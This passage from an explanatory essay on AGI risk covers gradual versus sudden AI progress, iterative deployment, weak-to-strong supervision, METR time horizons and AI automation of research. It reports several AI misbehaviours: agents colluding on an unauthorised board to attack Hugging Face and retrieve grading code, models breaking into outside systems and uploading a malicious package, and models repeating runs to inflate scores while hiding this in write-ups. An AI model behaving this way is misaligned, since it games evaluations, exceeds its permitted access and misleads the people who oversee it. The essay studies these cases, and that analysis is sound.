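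Scores on individual tasks are less regular, partly because of how researchers mark them. Suppose a model must get all 20 words of an answer right, and its chance of getting each word right is independent of the others. At 80% accuracy per word it passes about 1% of the time, and at 99% about 82%, so a steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability. Shah and colleagues concede that this explanation offers limited comfort, because people often care whether the whole task succeeds. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and in their two examples that step involved roughly ten times as much training computation or more.

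They also warn that someone outside the company might find a cheap way to get much more out of a model already in use. Changing the harness greatly raised Astra's scores on ARC Prize's games, which shows that such gains can be large, at least on one benchmark.

Even continuous progress could be too fast for people to learn from. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes this objection to OpenAI, which cites continuity as a reason for confidence in its step-by-step approach. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit known for its pessimism about superintelligence, though the piece gives only its author's views. The author points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, however steep. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the world after AGI to differ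 from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. People could predict a change that large and still be unable to manage it.

DeepMind avoids this confusion by measuring continuity against inputs instead of the calendar, but faster progress would still leave developers less time to test their safety methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that tested its safety methods after every tenfold increase would have about a year for each round. If AI researchers made growth ten times faster, the developer would have about five weeks, even though the continuity assumption would still hold because the steps would be the same size.

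Nobody knows whether growth will speed up like that. Shah and colleagues consider a simple model in which AI does all the research on its own software, using a fixed stock of chips. Growth in this model depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and it keeps accelerating if r is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where one study estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields, the study's median estimates were above 1 but too uncertain to be conclusive.

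### Do safety researchers need real systems?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to imagine AGI as a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, people could only practise for that moment, and it made sense to treat current systems as more dangerous than they seemed. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore favours iterative deployment, which means releasing each system, studying how people use it and applying the lessons to the next.

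OpenAI's example of the old approach is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it initially withheld for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, who was involved in discussions about the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, just as its current philosophy recommends. He says none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He also fears that OpenAI's new account puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release, so the company will keep releasing products unless the evidence of imminent danger is overwhelming.

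If Brundage is right about GPT-2, a developer can believe in gradual progress and still release its models cautiously. The lack of a disaster afterwards does not show that the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew how people would use the model. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, but he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be so similar.

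A MIRI author objects to the idea that people can learn about alignment only by building more advanced models. The author argues that scientists can test a theory against existing observations and have no duty to run an experiment they think may kill everyone. Shah and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation before testing a bomb. The physicists could do this because they understood the relevant physics, but researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained network will do. The example therefore shows that safety work can precede a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that AI researchers already know how to do that work.

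Byrnes works from another kind of real system, the human brain. He studies the social instincts in its reward system, hoping that programmers could reproduce them in AI. He says a slightly less capable scheming AI would not help him much, because he lacks an idea for making it trustworthy. He is trying to develop a safety method without a stronger model, though his research may fail.

Real systems are much harder to replace for studying problems that arise from how a particular model behaves. Theory alone is unlikely to have revealed that Mythos 5's answers about its attack differed from its conduct. But researchers can learn such things without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI says it may test a dangerous model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools it produces. It also calls lessons from earlier models or different training methods useful but "not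 definitive" for future systems. The need to study real models is therefore a good reason to experiment on them, but a weaker reason to sell them widely.

### Using today's models to align their successors

Researchers also hope to use present models as assistants in safety research. Shah and colleagues expect AI eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because people will not keep up otherwise. In one method, which they call amplified oversight, two copies of a model point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy's answer contains a subtle error, the other should explain it, so the judge can penalise an error they would have missed alone.

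A more ambitious plan is bootstrapping, in which people align one AI, that AI helps to align a somewhat more capable successor, and so on. Christiano had earlier proposed something similar. In an exchange in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he describes building weak agents that are not internally optimising for anything problematic, combining them in a way that adds capability without adding such a problem, and repeating the process. The post questions whether a large group of limited agents could together achieve a powerful understanding unless they were, in effect, running an AGI program that none of them understood. It compares this to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following rules, so that the person's good intentions would not affect the answers.

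Bootstrapping also has to work many times in a row. If each AI independently had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, all ten of ten generations would succeed about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance, they would all succeed about 90% of the time. A capable assistant might improve the odds by repairing faults it inherited, while a deceptive one might deliberately pass them on. Shah and colleagues say that bootstrapping is possible only with a genuinely aligned model. Security measures might prevent a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it could still sabotage safety research in ways that are hard for people to detect.

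A MIRI author calls OpenAI's version of this plan dangerous because nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably tries to solve alignment. The plan needs an AI capable enough to solve the problem but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether such a level of capability exists. OpenAI admits that its belief in using intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven", but cites as support its finding that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws. The MIRI author replies that this research appeared in 2022, a year before OpenAI announced that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

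The objection is strongest against relying on one very capable system to solve the whole problem. A model that can't solve alignment can still help by writing experimental code or checking a dataset. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up tasks like these first. But research on making AI more capable involves the same tasks, so they expect it and safety research to accelerate at roughly similar rates. Safety research could therefore get much faster and still not catch up with capabilities research.

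Byrnes doubts that the help would carry over to a new paradigm. He thinks language models are trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make a huge difference, and he does not know how to make even a weak version of the next kind of AI trustworthy. Supervising a stronger system could also corrupt an AI that began with good motives. If the stronger system's goals shifted as it discovered new concepts and options, the supervisor would have to learn the same ideas to judge that system's work, and the supervisor's goals might shift too.

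Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replies in the comments on Byrnes's essay that many current techniques would transfer, including training on human feedback, examining a network's internal workings, and controlling a model that people do not trust. He thinks developers could use a language model as a component of a MuZero-like system, and that a weaker version of any new AI would appear before a full AGI. Methods for examining internal workings could plausibly work on any neural network. Training on human feedback is harder to transfer, because Byrnes's new AI would have no human-like behaviour for the feedback to select.

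### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, OpenAI researchers tried to study this future problem with the models they already had. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervising a superhuman AI with a weak model supervising a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They then calculated

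share of the gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak supervisor's score, S is the score of the strong model it taught, and C is the score of the strong model trained on correct answers. If these were 60, 75 and 90, the strong model would have recovered half the gap. If it had merely copied its supervisor, it would have recovered none.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

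| Task | Share of the gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Typically about half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 | Reinforcing the strong model's confidence in its own answers, which raised this to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
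| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Roughly 10% | Additional training without labels |

The strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a capable model can already represent the task well, so weak labels only need to elicit that ability. But results were worst for predicting people's preferences, which is an actual step in training an assistant to behave well. Passing labels through intermediate models, a small-scale version of bootstrapping, did not improve results on that task. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

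They also identified two ways the real problem could be harder. Today's strong models were trained on many human answers to questions like those in the tests, but nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. Future models will probably also be very good at predicting people, so they might reproduce a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 reproduced a small model's.

Later research has clarified when the method fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the method is limited mainly by the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training the strong model too long on weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) cites earlier findings that such training can lead the strong model to deceive and make it worse at reasoning. *Selective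 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries letting the strong model identify when it needs the weak labels. This worked in experiments where the strong and weak models differed only in size, but future systems may also reason and plan differently.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures a particularly worrying kind of error, in which the strong model is confidently wrong and its weak supervisor is uncertain. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", though a model could make such an error without intending to deceive anyone. Of the quantities studied, the variance of the strong model's predictions was most strongly associated with these errors. Measuring that variance might help researchers find dangerous cases, provided the association also holds for models much more capable than their human supervisors.

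OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ran the original experiment, dissolved after its two leaders left in 2024, according to Nolan. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never fulfilled a promise to give the team 20% of the company's computing power.

### Do society and regulators need practice?

In an earlier statement of its plans for AGI, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and harms of AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were fairly low. It wanted to minimise situations where the world has only one chance to get something right. It thought planning without experience would be very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Shah and colleagues add that users may discover an ability that the developer missed, and for ordinary harms prefer to release a technology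 in stages, observe what goes wrong and respond, because premature rules can do more harm than good.

They do not extend this to harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, because people cannot wait for those to happen before responding. A regulator may learn from chatbot fraud how to investigate a company or require an incident report, but it learns less about how to stop an agent that resists correction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual releases may expose the public to dangerous behaviour before developers have dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach reckless experimentation on the public.

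The need for practice is also a reason to slow AI development. Legislators learn little from one generation of AI if the next arrives before they have finished investigating the first. In its earlier statement, OpenAI said that developers might need to slow down to give society time to adapt, even if they had no technical reason to do so.

### Does building the stepping stones speed up the race?

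In the same statement, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment, and said it would significantly change its plans if such harms came to outweigh the benefits. A successful product attracts investment and gives competitors a reason to hurry. MIRI's author wants the companies to stop racing to build superintelligence. Shah and colleagues point out that one cautious company may accomplish little if a reckless rival goes ahead, but this argument against restraint by a single company doesn't apply to an agreement that binds them all.

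Whether building stronger models sooner helps safety research can depend on whether the research needs those models or merely benefits from them. Suppose AGI is 60 months away, and building the next generation of models now would bring it 12 months closer. Safety researchers would have 48 months instead of 60, but having better models to study would make their work k times as productive. They would get more done overall if 48k > 60, so k would have to exceed 1.25. If the new models brought AGI 40 months closer, k would have to exceed 3. If the models were necessary, the research would achieve nothing without them, so even one month with them would be better than 60 months without them.

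Nobody has measured either k or how much a new generation of models shortens the time left before AGI. Christiano guessed that researchers might work several times more efficiently if they had AGI itself to study, so the gain from one more generation of models is probably smaller. OpenAI's earlier statement sensibly proposed the criterion that safety should progress faster relative to capability than it has so far. That will be hard if AI assistance speeds up both at the same rate, as Shah and colleagues expect for the near future.

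Sam Altman has argued that developing AI early could make the transition to AGI safer. If companies held back while chipmakers kept producing, a developer could later use all the accumulated hardware at once, and capabilities might jump. This argument holds only if the chips would have accumulated anyway. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, presumably in part because AI products have succeeded. A company that releases a popular model may use up some of today's spare hardware while encouraging investors to pay for much more.

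Researchers can also learn a good deal from existing models. Burns and colleagues said one advantage of their method is that it works with any pair of weak and strong models and does not require the most expensive ones. A halt to building larger models would still allow such experiments, but it would delay research on problems that appear only in stronger models, such as the sensitivity to signs of testing that set Fable 5.2 apart from Fable 5.1.

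## Has the record so far shown a smooth path or a break?

OpenAI and DeepMind both plan to learn from each generation of AI before building the next, which works only if capabilities grow in manageable steps. Byrnes expects a sharp break when somebody discovers a better kind of algorithm. The evidence since ChatGPT includes both what AI systems have become able to do and how they have misbehaved. Danger may not rise steadily even if ability does, so the two should be considered separately.

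### Measuring ability in human working time

The most widely discussed measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then gets six tries at each task, and researchers fit a curve to its record, roughly

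p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, and h is the agent's time horizon.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can run. Agents usually work several times faster than people when they succeed. The human testers start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks around that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

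METR added longer tasks in 2026 because the best models could already do most of the old ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, faster than METR (2026) estimated in January.

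| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, for all models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Growth has been fairly smooth, but it has also sped up. METR found that an exponential curve fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, the curve the simplest kind of self-improvement would produce. The later acceleration is a good reason to repeat that comparison.

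The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

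Noisy measurements have also made forecasting difficult. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours seven weeks later, which made her forecast look much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old suite had few very long tasks. METR (2026) warned in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices for the same reason, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. November's figure of 27 hours, from the new suite, is close to Cotra's original forecast.

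A straight line on the chart means steady progress only if each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore move a model quickly through that range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent leaps of earlier years may have been small gains in ability. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds close to the same amount of difficulty, so the problem matters less for recent models.

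### From benchmarks to ordinary work

METR's latest tests also included work that requires judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning much more easily where a program can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models' judgement may still be improving but lagging behind their performance on checkable tasks.

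The gap is large inside AI companies too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work with other people's extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing. METR has long warned that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Naam's comparison is therefore stronger evidence against forecasters who treat benchmark horizons as a measure of real work than against METR's measurements.

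In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work done at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They set tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. When an Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, and he expected that to change only by the end of the decade.

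### Proofs that nobody had written

AI produced extraordinary results in autumn 2026 in mathematics, where answers can be checked. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on. In November people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects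 any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat sides.

Some months earlier, Byrnes had told Liron, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, that language models struggle more the further they get from anything on the internet, in books, or in data that AI companies commission. He also admitted that the coding agents of early 2026 would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. The proofs are evidence against his claim as he put it then, because generations of mathematicians had worked on these problems without leaving a solution for a model to imitate.

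Byrnes could defend his view with his remark that chess engines keep improving at chess. Mathematics might be similar, because a proof checker lets developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on human examples. Nobody has a checker for founding a company, the test he prefers. But this defence weakens another part of his case. If search produced the proofs, language models already have the ingredient he fears, and the break between present AI and the next kind would be less sharp than he expects.

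In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who thought that if a far better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. The hypothesis carried a million-dollar prize, he replied, and nobody had solved that either, perhaps because the proof was simple but hard to find. The example still supports him in one respect, since a problem that went unsolved for more than 160 years has suddenly been solved. But he also predicted that language models would help discover a new paradigm only as ordinary research tools do, such as programming libraries. AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis might contribute much more. Byrnes says he is not sure he would care if it did, because the danger he studies begins once the new kind of AI exists.

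### A training method the models did not find

Epoch's test of AI as a researcher gave a less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a technique, recently published by human researchers, for training a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper describing it, to invent their own technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and was responsible for the whole project from the first idea to the write-up.

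Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after correcting for its method slowing down training. The improvement also seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and the records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its repeats out of its write-up entirely.

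Two newer models, Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, without mentioning its source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that the models have trouble carrying out research as well as coming up with ideas.

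Epoch's test covers one discovery and is demanding, because it compares the models with a human project that was successful enough to publish. Nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would have matched that project. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast and say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

The contrast with mathematics is probably due largely to how reliably results can be checked. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a reliable checker will reject every failure. Training results are noisy, so more attempts produce more false successes as well as more real ones. Someone then has to tell them apart, and the models in this test could not do so reliably.

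### How gradual progress can have sudden effects

Repeated attempts also explain how steady improvement can lead to an abrupt result. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving some theorem on each try. With 1,000 independent tries, it has about a 1% chance of at least one proof. If its successor's chance per try is 1 in 1,000, the same number of tries gives about a 63% chance. A famous problem can therefore go from unsolved to solved while the chance of solving it on any one try is still small.

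Employers can stop supervising an agent just as abruptly. Suppose a completed job is worth $100 and an unnoticed failure costs $400. Leaving the agent unsupervised is then profitable only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Astra's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes in the estimate mentioned earlier, so a company with these costs would still have a person supervise day-long jobs. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the agent would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour jobs after about ten months, and every company with similar costs would have a reason to withdraw supervision at around the same time. Real companies have different costs and are slow to change, so the change would be more spread out over time.

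The largest jump could come in AI research itself. If AI did a share f of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work would double the speed, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast. So most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks that still need people. But experiments take time on a limited supply of chips, so that part of the work would not become instant.

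This process may have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI has sped up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

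Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

Doubled speed is compatible with Epoch's result, because AI that takes over half the work, mostly engineering, would double the speed without inventing anything. But Cotra's extrapolation holds only if AI takes over the other half too. That half includes choosing what to try and honestly assessing whether it worked, both of which Sol and Fable 5 did badly.

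### The break-ins of summer 2026

The evidence on misbehaviour consists mostly of incidents, and the largest was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, more than stealing the answers. OpenAI has since disclosed that five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

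Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The British institute's test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, was a separate case.

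The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport blames the companies. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that OpenAI took an ordinary tool, which millions of programmers use with few problems, then gave it dangerous features, removed its restrictions and ran it with poor containment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one goes long enough without crashing to win a contest. He thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence. He expects these companies to cause harm of the kind seen in this incident, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and argues that more responsible testing would prevent it.

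Newport's explanation accounts well for how the agents got out, but less well for what they did next. Experimental cars crash separately, but these agents shared information and more than half of them took part. He also attributes the recklessness to a belief in superintelligence specific to OpenAI and Anthropic, yet CNN and *The Indian Express* report that Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions by their own models. Either carelessness is common in the industry, or capable agents tend to do this when a test makes it possible.

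The agents' motive is the most striking detail for people who fear AGI. Cohen predicted that an advanced agent would take an interest in the process that delivers its reward, and these agents looked for the process that produced their scores. This matches only the first step of his argument, because an agent can want to know how it is scored without planning to seize control of the scoring.

The two readings can both be true. A better sandbox can prevent a particular accident without removing the tendency behind it. The number of agents also matters. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would do so, and a shared message board would let the rest follow. A programmer who uses one agent at a time could work for years without seeing such an attack.

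### Do failures become more coherent?

Cohen and Newport disagree partly about how to expect more capable AI to fail. An AI might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might act erratically, without pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure which of these failures becomes more common as models improve.

Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats: a model that always gives the same wrong answer has errors that are all bias. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define a model's incoherence as

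variance / (bias² + variance)

so 0 means that it always fails in the same way and 1 means that its failures are entirely random. The tasks included difficult science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. They also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards a goal, to see what changes as such networks grow.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, in all the models and tasks they measured. The effect of model size varied by experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, a forecast close to Newport's. They think this makes it relatively more important to study how training can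 reward the wrong thing.

The measure can rise even when a model becomes less erratic, a weakness that matters for that forecast. Suppose an older model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 25%. A newer model reduces both to 0.05. Incoherence has doubled to 50%, even though total error has fallen by three quarters and variance has halved. In such a case, developers have removed systematic errors faster than random ones. Also, a model that answers a science question wrongly has failed at what it was trying to do, so such errors may be weak evidence about an agent that competently does something people don't want.

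Replays of the British incident illustrate how a model's behavior can look erratic across whole runs but be almost completely consistent at a particular step. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in only about a fifth of its original runs. When researchers restarted it just before a key step in its attack, however, it carried on every time unless they told it not to. Chance may have determined which of the original runs reached that point.

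### Continuity of capability and continuity of risk

METR's trend, the proofs and Epoch's tests support the view that AI capability grows gradually, at least where answers are easy to check, though the growth is getting faster. They cannot rule out the break that Byrnes predicts, because he expects the new kind of AI to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, and a smooth record for language models is consistent with that. A language model doing something he said it never would is evidence against his view, and the proofs come closer to this than any point on METR's chart.

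The break-ins and the "Hot Mess" study are evidence about risk. The systems behind the break-ins were not AGI in Glenn's sense, which makes an abrupt change in the kind of danger less likely. But nobody has established a doubling time for misconduct. The number of incidents depends on how many agents companies run and how well they contain them, and the rate can rise or fall as models become more capable. In the British institute's simulated exercises, attacks on outsiders became more common over three successive OpenAI models but almost disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Either training had made the model more careful or it had become better at recognising tests.

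## Do catastrophic risks depend on AGI?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not AGI in Glenn's sense, and some dangers could come from even less general systems. Someone who wants to start an epidemic already has the motive and can do the physical work, so they would use AI only for the expertise they lack. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that competence in one dangerous field is enough for a disaster, and compares such a model to a toddler with a gun. Because AI abilities have been so uneven, Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in others. However, it thinks loss of control does depend on AGI.

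*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) instead puts the risks on a single scale of capability. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, thought that models little better than those of early 2025 could run huge numbers of personalised email scams, slightly better ones could carry out mass surveillance, and considerably better ones could cause mass unemployment. He listed bioweapons at the far end, next to takeover, among the risks people associate with AI that beats humans at basically everything. Transformer argues that making a bioweapon requires only part of that ability, so it helps to ask about generality and autonomy separately.

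| Risk | Does it need generality? | Does it need autonomy? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | No | No | A person with a motive and a laboratory |
| Large-scale hacking | No | No, but autonomy lets one attacker reach more targets | Software that nobody has repaired |
| Concentration of power | Not for surveillance, but largely yes for replacing officials and soldiers | Some | A ruler or company that controls the AI |
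| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes, but many specialised systems could supply it together | Some | Competitive pressure to replace people |
| Deliberate takeover by an AI | A wide range of skills | Yes | A goal that people stand in the way of |

Even an AI takeover may not require a system that meets most definitions of AGI. An AI that seized control would have to plan, hack and persuade, and later keep power stations and chip factories running. It could do all that and still fall short in several of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI.

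### A laboratory trial with novices

Much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from written tests of knowledge, such as the one on which OpenAI's o3 beat expert virologists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's knowledge helps beginners do hands-on biology work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make does not cause disease. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. The staff who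 judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

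So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range allows for anything from mild harm to substantial benefit, though it probably rules out the dramatic help that some people feared from those models.

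The result is also dated, because GPT-5 became available to the participants only in the last two weeks of the study and later models are far more capable, at least at the software tasks that METR measures. Carlini says he once took too much comfort from a weak model. In 2019 he attended an OpenAI dinner as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 only because it was too weak to do any harm, and that the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

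The trial also doesn't test the case Transformer describes, a malicious expert. An expert can recognise a wrong DNA sequence and ask for a better one, while a novice may not notice the error. Smith's terrorist would hack into automated laboratories, where a lack of manual skill would not matter. On the other hand, the researchers gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

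### Hacking with known flaws

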